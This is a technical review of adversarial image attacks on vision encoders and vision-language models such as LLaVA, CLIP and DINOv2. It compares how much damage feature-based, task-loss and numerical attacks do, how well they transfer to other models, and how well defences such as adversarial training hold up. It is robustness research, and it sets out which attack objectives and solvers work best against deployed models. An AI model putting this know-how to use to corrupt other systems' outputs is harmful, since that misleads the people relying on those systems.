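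The other is an objective that doesn't track harm. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss inconsistent if an attack could fully maximise it and still fail. Wong and colleagues' proxy rewards large activations, and the two-head example showed that such a proxy can rise while every answer stays correct. With a larger budget, the optimiser may enlarge activations without harming the captions further.

Plotting the proxy's final value at each budget would help show whether the optimiser or the objective is at fault. If the value stops rising at 16/255, the optimiser is probably stuck. If it keeps rising while the captions stay the same, the objective is at fault. Wong and colleagues show the proxy rising during optimisation but give only task scores for the different budgets. Another test would be to compute the proxy for images from a feature attack. If those images do more harm with smaller activations,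 the proxy would be a poor guide to damage even with a better optimiser.

Wong and colleagues instead see damage growing with the budget in the sweep, from 1.25 down to 0.899, and take this as a sign that larger perturbations amplify floating-point errors. They acknowledge that the growth is not linear and suggest that instability may build up unevenly across layers. The sweep does not test this suggestion, because uneven build-up could fit a curve of almost any shape. Their account would be stronger if the measured rounding error also levelled off at 16/255, but they do not report the error for each budget.

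They also point to the flat scores under Gaussian noise as a contrast. If the noise kept its standard deviation of 25.5 levels throughout, its size would have grown only from about 21 levels at 32/255 to about 25 at 64/255, because the higher limit hardly affects it. Uniform noise at 64/255 would have a size of 37 levels, and an attack that used its full budget could reach 64. The flat scores show that LLaVA tolerates moderate noise well, but at the largest budgets they don't compare noise and attack at equal size.

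## Which attack does more damage, and to how many tasks?

Pulfer and colleagues made the most direct comparison, running task-loss attacks and feature attacks on the same images, both at 40 dB. They attacked a classification head and a segmentation head on a frozen DINOv2 backbone. The small version of the backbone has 21 million parameters and the larger one has 85 million.

| Perturbation computed on | Small: classification | Small: segmentation | Larger: classification | Larger: segmentation |
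|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean image) | 96.3 | 81.4 | 97.0 | 80.8 |
| Classification loss | 0.0 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 14.1 |
| Segmentation loss | 40.6 | 9.2 | 43.9 | 8.9 |
| Features: class token | 7.9 | 19.2 | 11.8 | 23.5 |
| Features: patch tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Features: both | 2.0 | 13.3 | 2.1 | 11.8 |

*Accuracy and region overlap, in per cent, after each attack on DINOv2. Lower means more damage.*

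On the small model, each task-loss attack does the most damage to its own task, but the feature attack on patch tokens comes within 0.1 points of it on classification and 2.4 points on segmentation. The feature attack is also the safest choice for an attacker who doesn't know which task the victim runs, because it never leaves a score above 11.6, while the classification attack can leave a score of 19.8 and the segmentation attack 40.6.

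Pulfer and colleagues conclude that task-loss attacks do not transfer well to other tasks. The segmentation attack supports this conclusion, since it removes only a little over half of the classifier's accuracy. The classification attack fits less well. On the small model, it does 85% as much damage to segmentation as the segmentation attack does, and on the larger model, 93% as much. On the larger model, it even harms segmentation more than the feature attack on the class token does. A task-loss attack can therefore transfer better than a feature attack aimed at the wrong tokens.

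Part of that spread may come from the scoring. In Pulfer and colleagues' example images, the classification attack often leaves an object's outline almost intact and changes only its class, such as from bus to train. A well-traced bus with the wrong label adds nothing to the region-overlap score, so the attack would do less harm to an application that needed only the outline than a score of 19.8 suggests. The design of the segmentation head may also affect the spread. In their tests across many backbones, the head uses the class token alongside every patch token, so an attack that corrupts the class token affects every pixel of the mask. If the heads in the table work the same way, a head that used only patch tokens might be harder to damage through the classification loss.

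Pulfer and colleagues then extended the comparison to 18 backbones. Averaged over the two tasks, the feature attack was nearly as effective as the task-loss attacks, and it worked better on smaller models. It was clearly less effective on some MAE and I-JEPA models, which learn by predicting hidden parts of an image. On DINOv2, it sometimes reduced classification accuracy more than the classification attack did. On ten easy ImageNet classes, DINOv2's accuracy was 0.2% after the feature attack and 4.4% after the classification attack. The classification attack did more damage to MSN, another backbone, leaving it with 5.1% accuracy, compared with 9.9% after the feature attack. The classification attack probably could have done better on DINOv2, because it uses a margin between probabilities, whose gradient shrinks when the classifier is very confident.

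### Retrieval, CLIP and PaliGemma

The same feature attack also breaks systems that have no trained head, such as image retrieval systems, which compare feature vectors to find other photographs of the same building. On a benchmark of Oxford buildings, the small DINOv2 model's average precision fell from 82.1 to 0.6 on the easy queries and from 41.4 to 0.5 on the hard ones. The largest DINOv2 model, with 1.1 billion parameters, did slightly better, falling from 85.2 to 7.4 on the easy queries and from 52.3 to 4.2 on the hard ones.

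CLIP can classify an image by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of class names. On ImageNetV2, a newer test set with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the attack cut CLIP's accuracy from 55.95% to 0.03%. The correct class was among CLIP's top five for 0.21% of images. Both scores are below those expected from random guessing, which are 0.1% and 0.5%. The attack therefore leaves features that count against the right answer, rather than only erasing information.

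Results for PaliGemma, the vision-language model, depend much more on the task. At 40 dB, the CIDEr score for captions fell by 88%. Accuracy fell from 72.5% to 38.7% on questions with numeric answers, and from 95.9% to 76.0% on yes-or-no questions. Yes-or-no answers are easier to guess, which probably explains much of the difference.

These three experiments show that feature attacks affect many tasks, but they do not compare feature attacks with task-loss attacks. Pulfer and colleagues did not attack the same systems using a retrieval, captioning or question-answering loss.

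### Depth estimation as an exception

Silva and colleagues tested more tasks and included an attack designed for each. On ImageNetV2 at 2/255, PGD on the classification loss changed the predicted label of 99.8% to 100% of images across three vision transformers. Their combined attack on attention and embeddings changed 97.4% to 98.4% without using labels. This test is too easy to separate strong attacks, since the one-step sign method also succeeded on at least 99.7% of images.

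Their other tests show larger differences:

| Task, model and measure | Clean | Attention only | Embedding only | Both | Rival attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text retrieval, CLIP: correct caption missing from top ten | – | 74.8% | 97.4% | 97.7% | 83.6% (SGA, image only) |
| Captioning, BLIP-2: CIDEr | 1.29 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.88 (SGA) |
| Segmentation, small DINOv2: overlap | 0.420 | 0.008 | 0.026 | 0.008 | 0.010 (segmentation loss) |
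| Depth, larger DINOv2: error | 0.46 | 1.35 | 1.07 | 1.34 | 2.74 (depth loss) |

*Results from Silva and colleagues, at 2/255 for retrieval and 8/255 for the rest. Higher means more damage for retrieval and depth, lower for captioning and segmentation.*

Displacing the embedding does more damage to classification and retrieval, while attacking attention does more damage to captioning, segmentation and depth estimation. Silva and colleagues argue that this is because captions, masks and depth maps depend on spatial relations that attention carries. A simpler explanation may be that the attention attack disturbs the patch tokens that captioning and segmentation use. The attention term covers only patch tokens, whereas CLIP's embedding summarizes the whole image. Mei and colleagues found a similar pattern without attacking attention, as targeting patch tokens damaged captions more than targeting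 the class token. Testing an attack on patch-token features against the same depth and segmentation models would help decide between the two explanations.

SGA pushes an image away from its matching text, which is close to attacking the retrieval objective directly. Yet the feature attack beats SGA when both may change only the image, and does slightly better than the version of SGA that also changes the text, which reaches 95.7%. For retrieval at least, an attacker seems to gain little from knowing the captions.

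Depth estimation is the clearest case of a task-loss attack doing far more damage. The attention attack adds only 48% as much error as the depth attack on the small DINOv2 model and 39% as much on the larger one. Much of this gap may come from how the tasks are scored. Accuracy and overlap can't fall below zero, so two strong attacks get similar scores. Depth error has no comparable limit, so an attacker who uses the depth loss can keep pushing each predicted distance further from the truth. A feature attack also corrupts the prediction, but it isn't optimized to maximize the depth error.

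### Captions and questions

Mei and colleagues tested how much attacking a vision-language model on one task affects its performance on others. They ran APGD on LLaVA-1.5-7B with a perturbation limit of 4/255, using the loss from each of three tasks separately: COCO captioning, VQAv2 and OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge. They then tested each set of perturbed images on all three tasks. Their own patch-token attack needs only one perturbation per image for all three.

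| Perturbation computed on | COCO captions | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean image) | 115.5 | 74.5 | 58.9 |
| Caption loss | 13.1 | 45.9 | 25.7 |
| VQAv2 loss | 58.5 | 25.3 | 41.7 |
| OK-VQA loss | 43.8 | 53.3 | 14.6 |
| Patch tokens | 7.1 | 38.4 | 21.9 |

*CIDEr for captions and accuracy for questions, in LLaVA-1.5-7B.*

Task-targeted attacks do a good deal of damage to other tasks in the results of Mei and colleagues, who describe it as slight. The caption attack removes 38% of VQAv2 accuracy and 56% of OK-VQA accuracy, compared with 48% and 63% for the patch-token attack. On average over the three tasks, the patch-token attack does 88% as much damage as the task's own attack. The caption attack does 78% as much, the VQAv2 attack 65% and the OK-VQA attack 71%.

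Similar tasks do not necessarily share weaknesses. The caption attack harms each set of questions more than an attack on the other set does. This could be because a caption usually mentions several objects and what they are doing, so an attacker has to disturb much of the image's content to make the whole caption unlikely, whereas an answer is often a single word about one detail. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

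The patch-token attack beats APGD on captions but loses to it on both sets of questions. On questions, a task-loss attacker can push the model away from the correct answer directly, while a feature attacker mostly corrupts what the model sees and leaves it free to guess from the wording. On captions, APGD may simply be a weak representative of task-loss attacks. A stronger one, the Ensemble attack, combines several attacks on the task loss:

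| Attack | Model parts used | COCO captions | Flickr30k captions | TextVQA | Hours for COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 115.5 | 77.5 | 37.1 | 1.3 |
| APGD | Whole model | 13.1 | 9.5 | 8.1 | 25.5 |
| Ensemble | Whole model | 3.1 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 41.9 |
| VT-Attack, 1,000 steps | Part of the model | 12.2 | 12.3 | 10.0 | 65.0 |
| Patch tokens, 4/255, 100 steps | Vision encoder | 7.1 | 6.3 | 10.1 | 8.5 |
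| Patch tokens, 8/255, 50 steps | Vision encoder | 5.5 | 4.5 | 9.4 | 5.3 |

*Damage to LLaVA-1.5-7B and computing time, from Mei and colleagues. They estimated the times for APGD and Ensemble from smaller samples.*

Ensemble does more damage than the patch-token attack on all three datasets, even when the patch-token attack has a budget of 8/255. The difference is large on TextVQA, where LLaVA answers nothing correctly under Ensemble but still scores about 10 under the patch-token attack.

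The feature attack's main advantage is its speed. Mei and colleagues advertise an eightfold speedup over Ensemble for the 50-step version at 8/255. The 100-step version at 4/255 is about five times as fast as Ensemble and three times as fast as APGD.

The attacks rank similarly on CLIP image classification over twelve datasets. Average accuracy is 58.8% on clean images. An attack that uses the class names lowers it to 1.3% at a budget of 4/255. The patch-token attack lowers it to 7.3% at the same budget and 4.1% at 8/255, so it does less damage even with twice the budget.

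The comparison with a black-box attack is harder to draw conclusions from. Mei and colleagues used FOA-Attack, which computes its perturbations on substitute encoders and aims to make the victim model describe a chosen target image. They report that at 4/255 it took more time than their attack and did little damage to a second task, but they show this only in a chart. FOA-Attack is also designed for larger perturbation budgets and a different goal, so we can't infer from its weak result at 4/255 how well it would perform under its intended conditions.

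Mei and colleagues' headline figure for the patch-token attack on question answering, a 75.7% loss, is the average for TextVQA over three vision-language models. The loss is 45.2% on VQAv2 and 37.3% on POPE. A class-token attack called AttackVLM-ii causes an average loss of about 29% on POPE, based on the scores of the individual models. Mei and colleagues report 42.4%, which would make it stronger than the patch-token attack on POPE, but they appear to have copied its averages from the VQAv2 rows.

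The patch-token attack isn't always the strongest either. On MiniGPT-4 at 8/255, it lowered the caption score to 10.0, while the class-token attack lowered it to 5.4. The paper's text gives 13.7 instead of 10.0 and describes the patch-token attack as consistently stronger. On mPLUG-Owl2, the patch-token attack was the strongest of the three but still left a caption score of 40.4, down from 139.2. In visual grounding, where a system finds the object that a phrase describes, it lowered accuracy on one test set from 48.2 to 27.1 at 2/255. The class-token attack lowered accuracy almost as much, to 28.9.

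### The numerical attack's scores

Wong and colleagues tested their attack on four models and five datasets at 16/255:

| Model | COCO captions | Flickr30k captions | TextVQA | VQAv2 | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 1.14 → 0.845 | 0.869 → 0.639 | 0.446 → 0.337 | 0.747 → 0.746 | 0.840 → 0.840 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.664 → 0.273 | 0.557 → 0.221 | 0.593 → 0.327 | 0.783 → 0.560 | 0.840 → 0.723 |
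| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.975 → 0.826 | 0.759 → 0.697 | 0.456 → 0.387 | 0.701 → 0.689 | 0.794 → 0.774 |
| Janus-Pro-1B | 0.466 → 0.454 | 0.415 → 0.412 | 0.485 → 0.361 | 0.608 → 0.612 | 0.866 → 0.818 |

*Scores on clean images and under the numerical attack. Captions use CIDEr-D, the other columns accuracy.*

Idefics3 accounts for most of the effect. It loses 59% of its COCO score, 60% of its Flickr30k score and 45% of its TextVQA accuracy, and it is the only model whose VQAv2 score drops sharply. Wong and colleagues report an average loss of about 13% over all tasks. The 20 relative losses in the table average 18%, but only 10% without Idefics3. The paper does not explain why this model is so much more fragile. Size alone can't be the reason, since LLaVA is nearly as large and loses far less.

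TextVQA is the only dataset on which the attack lowers every model's score by more than a tenth. The losses range from 15% to 45%, compared with at most 7% under random noise. Reading a sign or a label depends on fine detail, which may make it sensitive to many kinds of disturbance. On VQAv2, the attack has no measurable effect on LLaVA or Janus-Pro. Uniform noise lowers SmolVLM2's accuracy to 0.666, well below its 0.689 under the attack. LLaVA also scores slightly lower under Gaussian noise than under the attack, but the difference is too small to matter.

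The results show that the method can damage several tasks, but not that a single perturbed image can. Wong and colleagues optimise each image together with its prompt, and they do not test an image computed for the captioning prompt on a question, or vice versa. The numerical attack uses no task loss, but its perturbations could still be specific to a prompt. Swapping the prompts after the attack would be an easy way to test this. Pulfer and colleagues did test the same perturbed images on two heads, and Mei and colleagues leave the prompt out of the calculation.

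### Without an adversarial baseline

Wong and colleagues compare the numerical attack only with clean images and random noise in their benchmarks, so their results can't show whether it is stronger or weaker than a task-loss attack or a feature attack. The omission is surprising because they cite the patch-token attack of Mei and colleagues and include sign-method and PGD images in their activation maps, though they give no task scores for those images.

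Both papers tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same five datasets, which allows a rough comparison:

| Dataset | Loss under the numerical attack, 16/255 | Loss under the patch-token attack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 26% | 94% |
| Flickr30k captions | 26% | 92% |
| TextVQA | 24% | 73% |
| VQAv2 | 0% | 48% |
| POPE | 0% | 49% |

*Share of the clean score that LLaVA-1.5-7B loses in two separate papers. For POPE, the first column uses accuracy and the second F1, which combines precision and recall.*

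The patch-token attack does far more damage on every dataset, even though it is allowed only a quarter as much change per pixel. Wong and colleagues describe a limit of 16/255 as a common choice and cite Mei and colleagues, who used 16/255 only to test transfer between different encoders. Their main tests used 2/255 and 4/255.

The two teams each attacked their own sample of 500 images per dataset, and Mei and colleagues took their clean scores from the full datasets. Wong and colleagues report CIDEr-D instead of CIDEr. They also used float16 throughout the victim model, so the number format may differ, and the prompts and image processing may differ too. These differences probably have little effect, because the two papers' clean scores nearly match on COCO captions and VQAv2, though not on TextVQA (0.446 against 0.371).

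Both attacks ran for 100 steps, but the numerical attacker had more access because the gradients passed through the language model as well as the encoder. Differences in sampling or scoring are unlikely to explain the gap between a 94% loss and a 26% loss, since the weaker result had the larger budget. Still, a controlled comparison would have to run both attacks on the same images in the same software, and add an attack on the caption loss. It should also include Idefics3, which the numerical attack damages most and which Mei and colleagues did not test. The ranking on LLaVA might not hold for a model that reacts so differently.

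### Transfer to other models

All the results so far are for an attacker who can compute gradients on the victim model or its encoder. Few perturbations worked when Pulfer and colleagues transferred them to a different backbone at 40 dB. They then allowed 32 dB, which makes a perturbation about 2.5 times as large, and tried three solvers. They computed the perturbations on iBOT, a self-supervised vision transformer with 85 million parameters, and tested them on three backbones of the same size.

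| Solver | Objective | iBOT (source) | MSN | MAE | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Features | 0.1 | 75.1 | 49.5 | 85.5 |
| PGD | Classification loss | 5.5 | 63.3 | 44.3 | 83.1 |
| PGD with momentum | Features | 5.1 | 50.5 | 38.3 | 80.0 |
| PGD with momentum | Classification loss | 5.5 | 42.8 | 33.1 | 69.4 |
| SIA | Features | 0.5 | 17.9 | 13.5 | 39.2 |
| SIA | Classification loss | 2.5 | 20.7 | 17.6 | 42.1 |

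*Classification accuracy after perturbations computed on iBOT. Lower means better transfer.*

With PGD, the feature attack does more damage than the task-loss attack to the source model but less to the other three, possibly because it exploits details that only the source model has. SIA discourages perturbations that depend on such details by applying random transformations to blocks of the image during the attack. With SIA, the feature attack transfers slightly better than the task-loss attack. The choice of solver affects accuracy much more than the choice of objective. Switching from PGD to SIA lowers MSN's accuracy under the feature attack by 57 points, while switching the objective never changes a score by more than 12 points.

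Retrieval experiments do not favour feature attacks either: in two papers, SGA transferred better than a feature attack computed on the same kind of CLIP encoder. Silva and colleagues computed perturbations on a CLIP vision transformer and tried them on three other image-text models. The perturbations pushed the correct caption out of first place for 2.4% to 6.4% of images, compared with 3.9% to 11.2% for SGA. In a similar test by Mei and colleagues, their patch-token attack succeeded on 16.6% of images against ALBEF, one of the same three models, while SGA succeeded on 22.4%. SGA's success rate on ALBEF was only 3.9% in Silva and colleagues' paper, so the set-ups must differ a good deal.

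Vision-language models that share an encoder are much easier to attack. LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes and OpenFlamingo-9B have different language models, but all use a CLIP encoder of the same design. The patch-token attack at 4/255 reduced their COCO caption scores to 7.1, 6.5 and 3.7, respectively. An attacker with access to that encoder doesn't need to know which language model receives its output.

Most of the damage disappears when the target model uses a different encoder from the one the perturbation was computed on. When Mei and colleagues computed perturbations of 16/255 on CLIP, MiniGPT-4, which uses the encoder from BLIP-2, lost 43% of its caption score, while mPLUG-Owl2 lost 6% and Qwen-VL lost 5%. Without a random-noise control at 16/255, it is unclear whether the attack caused any of the two smaller losses. Perturbations computed on the attack-resistant FARE encoder transferred better,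 reducing the three scores by 91%, 33% and 27%, respectively.

Transfer in the reverse direction failed almost completely. Perturbations computed on Qwen-VL's encoder cut Qwen-VL's score to 19.3, but LLaVA still scored 119.4 and mPLUG-Owl2 128.3, both close to their clean scores. Mei and colleagues suggest that large vision-language models adapt their encoders so much that the features no longer resemble CLIP's. Their evidence is a t-SNE plot in which the features of three encoders form separate clusters. But separately trained encoders have no common coordinates, so their features would probably form separate clusters even if attacks transferred well.

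Wong and colleagues computed a new perturbation for each model and reused perturbations only across number formats of the same model, so it is unknown whether a numerical attack transfers to another model. Transfer could be poor if the large activations come mainly from a model's own weights and scaling, but the attack might transfer about as well as a feature attack if it mostly displaces features in the vision encoder.

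The models attacked in these four papers are old by October 2026 standards. CLIP dates from 2021, and DINOv2, BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4, OpenFlamingo, Qwen-VL, mPLUG-Owl2 and LLaVA-1.5 date from 2023. PaliGemma and Idefics3 came out in 2024. Even the newest, Janus-Pro and SmolVLM2, are from early 2025 and have only one to two billion parameters. None of the four papers includes an attack on a closed commercial model. An outside attacker has no access to such a model's gradients and would have to rely on transfer from a public encoder. In the Qwen-VL experiment, which tested this kind of transfer, a perturbation of 16/255 computed on ordinary CLIP lowered the caption score by only 5%.

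## Does a defence against one kind of attack stop the other?

The owner of a model can't know which objective an attacker will use, so a defence is more useful if it covers several. The best-known defence is adversarial training, the method Mądry and colleagues used, in which the trainer chooses weights that withstand attacks. The trainer must also choose an objective for those attacks, which can be either a task's loss or how far the features move.

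### Training with and without labels

TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses labels. It fine-tunes CLIP's vision encoder $f$ on ImageNet and treats the encoder as a classifier. The score $s_k$ of class $k$ is the cosine between the image's features and CLIP's embedding of a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". The trainer solves

$$\min_f \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} -\log \frac{e^{s_{y_i}(x_i+\delta)}}{\sum_k e^{s_k(x_i+\delta)}}.$$

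The inner maximisation is a task-loss attack on ImageNet classification. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, replaced it with a feature attack that needs no labels. Their method, FARE, solves

$$\min_f \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|f(x_i+\delta) - f_0(x_i)\|_2^2,$$

where $f_0$ is the original encoder with its weights fixed. In their experiments, both methods approximate the inner maximisation with ten steps of PGD. FARE's two passes over ImageNet cost about 0.2% as much computation as training CLIP did.

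FARE also limits how far the features of clean images can drift, because $\delta = 0$ is one of the permitted perturbations. An owner can therefore put the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining anything else. TeCoA does not limit this drift, because it preserves only the distinctions between ImageNet's class names, and the cosine similarity in its loss ignores the length of the feature vector. Training could double that length without changing the loss, but this would change the input to LLaVA's language model.

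In principle, FARE should also stop task-loss attacks. Suppose that after training no permitted perturbation moves the features further than $r$ from $f_0(x)$, and that a head's output changes by at most $L$ times the change in its features. Then no permitted perturbation can move the output by more than $Lr$ from its original clean value, whatever the attacker maximises. TeCoA gives no equivalent limit, because features can still move a long way in directions that don't change the ImageNet scores, and a caption may depend on those directions.

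The argument is incomplete for LLaVA because, as Mei and colleagues point out, FARE's training attack displaces the class token, whereas LLaVA uses the patch tokens. How well the protection carries over to LLaVA therefore has to be tested experimentally.

### Robust encoders under task-loss attacks

Schlarmann and colleagues put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B and attacked the whole model using the loss on its captions and answers. They first ran APGD in float16, then repeated the attack in float32 on the images where it had failed, because higher precision makes the attack stronger.

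| Encoder and training budget | COCO captions | Flickr30k captions | TextVQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no adversarial training | 115.5 → 3.1 | 77.5 → 1.0 | 37.1 → 0.0 | 74.5 → 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 98.4 → 30.3 | 57.1 → 15.3 | 24.1 → 8.8 | 66.9 → 21.8 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 → 31.0 | 71.1 → 17.5 | 31.9 → 9.1 | 71.7 → 23.0 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 → 35.3 | 48.6 → 19.5 | 20.7 → 9.3 | 63.2 → 31.7 |
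| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 → 40.9 | 61.6 → 22.8 | 27.6 → 10.9 | 68.3 → 30.5 |

*LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores on clean images and under task-loss attacks at 4/255, from Schlarmann and colleagues.*

Both defences partly protect against attacks that were not used in their training. FARE was trained without captions, questions or labels, and TeCoA used only class labels, yet each preserves a good part of the score that undefended CLIP loses almost entirely. However, LLaVA still loses 60% of its COCO score with either encoder trained at 4/255.

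FARE scores higher than TeCoA under attack mostly because its clean scores are higher. Averaged over the four datasets, the FARE encoder trained at 4/255 keeps 40% of its clean score under attack, while the TeCoA encoder keeps 43%. FARE lowers LLaVA's clean COCO score by 11%, compared with 24% for TeCoA. The losses are largest on TextVQA, which requires reading text, at 26% for FARE and 44% for TeCoA.

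Later work finds a similar drop in clean accuracy in classification. *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, a 2026 paper that trained both methods at 4/255, reports an average clean accuracy over 16 datasets of 56.2% for FARE and 49.6% for TeCoA. Its own method, R-Adapt, keeps the standard CLIP encoder frozen and uses a robust encoder only to provide a reference signal. This raises clean accuracy to about 65% with either FARE or TeCoA as the robust encoder.

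The choice of training objective also affects which classes stay protected. Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, observe that label-trained encoders often struggle with class names not seen in training, whereas FARE's robustness transfers better to new datasets. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) likewise describes FARE as a way to reduce TeCoA's overfitting. Larger perturbation budgets quickly reduce the protection. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), TeCoA's average accuracy over 14 datasets falls from about 18% under attack at 2/255 to 4% at 4/255.

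### Robust encoders under feature attacks

Mei and colleagues ran their patch-token attack against TeCoA and FARE encoders trained at 4/255, but allowed the attacker 8/255. They also tested each perturbation on the encoders it was not computed on.

| Perturbation computed on | LLaVA with CLIP | LLaVA with TeCoA | LLaVA with FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean image) | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 |
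| CLIP | 3.7 | 92.2 | 100.4 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.3 | 25.1 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 54.5 | 48.6 |

*COCO caption scores under feature attacks at 8/255, from Mei and colleagues.*

FARE's score of 48.6 against perturbations computed on itself overstates its robustness, because perturbations computed on TeCoA reduce the score to 25.1. An attacker with FARE's own weights should be able to do at least that much damage, so the direct attack must have missed much more harmful perturbations within its budget. This makes the score unreliable evidence that FARE is more robust than TeCoA, which scores 25.3 against perturbations computed on itself, even though FARE's training against a feature attack would lead one to expect an advantage. OpenFlamingo with the FARE encoder shows the same pattern, scoring 36.4 under the direct attack and 22.6 under perturbations from TeCoA.

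The figure of 48.6 therefore overstates FARE's robustness. Under the most harmful perturbation in the table, LLaVA scores almost the same with either encoder. The direct attack may have failed because cosine similarity poorly predicts harm on this encoder, or because 100 steps were too few. The paper's text gives TeCoA's average improvement over CLIP as 39.3 points, but its table gives 19.4.

*PA-Attack* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on a single feature attack. Its method also targets the vision encoder but uses prototypes and attention to guide the perturbation. Against TeCoA, it leaves a COCO score of 25.8, compared with 43.9 for the patch-token attack. Against FARE the difference is smaller, 47.5 compared with 51.1. (The paper calls its attack the stronger one, so these numbers must be the scores that remain.)

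Part of FARE's strength still seems to be specific to feature attacks. The task-loss attack of Schlarmann and colleagues reduced the FARE model's caption score to 40.9 at 4/255, a larger drop than the direct feature attack caused with twice the budget. An owner who tested FARE only against that feature attack would have overestimated how well it protects captions.

### Perturbations from robust encoders transfer better

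The table also shows that perturbations computed on ordinary CLIP barely affect the TeCoA and FARE models, while those computed on TeCoA and FARE severely damage the CLIP model. Mei and colleagues compare this to a Möbius band, because a more robust encoder protects its owner but also gives attackers a better source of perturbations.

The effect also appears in text retrieval. When FARE replaced CLIP as the source for the attack on ALBEF, the success rate rose from 16.6% to 35.4%. DRA, a method designed for transfer, reached 27.8% with ordinary CLIP as the source. The paper's explanation is that an attack on ordinary CLIP can exploit brittle details that only CLIP has, whereas a robust encoder does not respond to such details, so the attacker has to change features that other models also use.

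More robust encoders do not always produce perturbations that transfer better, though. Mei and colleagues found FARE more robust than TeCoA, yet perturbations from TeCoA do more damage to the CLIP model, reducing its score to 22.1, compared with 38.7 for those from FARE. The evidence supports a difference between robust and ordinary encoders, but gives little basis for ranking the robust ones.

### When a defence fails against another objective

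A more extreme case comes from *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026), which studies encoders that turn a medical image into a sequence of codes from a fixed list. It measures performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A defence called SQS preserved 73% to 94% of the AUC measured without an attack when the attacks were aimed at the boundaries between codes. Under a supervised attack, AUC fell to zero on every encoder tested, meaning the classifier ranked every negative case above every positive one.

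Adversarial training failed in a similar way. Fine-tuned encoders kept an average AUC of 0.80 to 0.92 against the margin objective they had trained on, but two attacks with other objectives reduced it to about zero on all encoders with learned codes. These encoders differ a lot from CLIP because rounding features to codes also blocks gradients, so the size of the failure may be different for CLIP. The result still shows that success against the training objective is not evidence of general robustness.

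One response is to train on both objectives. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tune two copies of CLIP, one with TeCoA's loss and one with FARE's, and each copy trains on its own attacks. Extra loss terms keep the copies' outputs on clean images similar, so that their weights stay close enough to average. After each step, the weights $\theta$ of the final model become

$$\theta \leftarrow \beta\theta + (1-\beta)\big[\gamma\,\theta_{\text{labels}} + (1-\gamma)\,\theta_{\text{features}}\big],$$

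where $\gamma$ sets the balance between the copies and $\beta$ makes the average change slowly. Nguyen and colleagues report that the combined model outperforms either method alone. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* also mixes the two ideas by penalising changes in both class scores and features during fine-tuning.

### Does ordinary fine-tuning protect a model?

Many model owners change a public backbone's weights to suit their own task. Pulfer and colleagues tested whether this also makes attacks less effective. They fine-tuned three backbones for ImageNet classification, once by retraining all the weights and once with LoRA, using rank-8 matrices in the attention layers. They then attacked the fine-tuned models with perturbations computed on the original backbones.

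| Attack | Backbone | No tuning | LoRA | Full tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | DINOv2 | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| Feature | MAE | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| Feature | MSN | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |
| Task-loss | DINOv2 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 92.0 |
| Task-loss | MAE | 5.9 | 6.1 | 77.1 |
| Task-loss | MSN | 5.1 | 6.0 | 75.7 |

*Classification accuracy in per cent, on ten ImageNet classes, under perturbations computed on the untuned backbone.*

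LoRA raises accuracy under the task-loss attack by less than one percentage point, which is almost no protection, and it helps only a little against the feature attack. Full tuning helps against both. On MAE and MSN, it helps less against the task-loss attack than against the feature attack, perhaps because the tuned model still classifies ImageNet photographs and so depends on many of the directions that the task-loss attack exploited. The feature attack may use more of its perturbation budget to change features that tuning has made irrelevant.

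However, these are transfer attacks, made without access to the tuned weights. The 92.4% therefore shows that the tuned model has moved away from the one the attack was computed on, not that it is hard to attack. Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned for classification, not against perturbations, so there is no reason to expect the model to resist an attacker who has the new weights and computes fresh gradients. Full tuning is useful as a defence only while those weights stay secret, and it gives up much of the convenience of a shared backbone.

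### Remedies for numerical attacks

Running LLaVA in float32 did not reduce the caption damage from Wong and colleagues' images, although higher precision is the obvious remedy for rounding error. They conclude that guaranteeing control of the effect requires controlling the whole network's Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. A small $L$ would limit all three kinds of attack, because none of them could move the exact output far. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a budget of 4/255 allows a perturbation of Euclidean length about 6.1, so the output could move by at most about $6.1L$. Some rounding error would remain, because every operation still rounds its own result.

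Wong and colleagues give several reasons why such bounds are hard to apply to large models. Computing the constant of a whole network is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Researchers therefore bound each layer and multiply the bounds, but in a deep network the product tends to grow very large or shrink towards zero. For example, LLaVA-1.5-7B has roughly 56 transformer layers across its encoder and language model, so the product would be about 208 if each layer had a constant of 1.1, and about 0.003 if each had a constant of 0.9. Wong and colleagues add that strict bounds limit what a network can express, which conflicts with the sharp attention a language model needs, and that training a bounded model would probably take an exponential amount of data.

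The main obstacle to a guarantee is that easily computed upper bounds are usually far too loose to rule out an attack. NP-hardness is a lesser obstacle, because a guarantee needs only an upper bound. None of the papers discussed here answers Wong and colleagues' argument directly, but robust encoders suggest a partial way round it. An image can reach the language model only through the encoder, so limiting the encoder's sensitivity would limit how much any image attack can change the language model's input, without a bound on the language model. Adversarial training reduces this sensitivity in practice but gives no guarantee.

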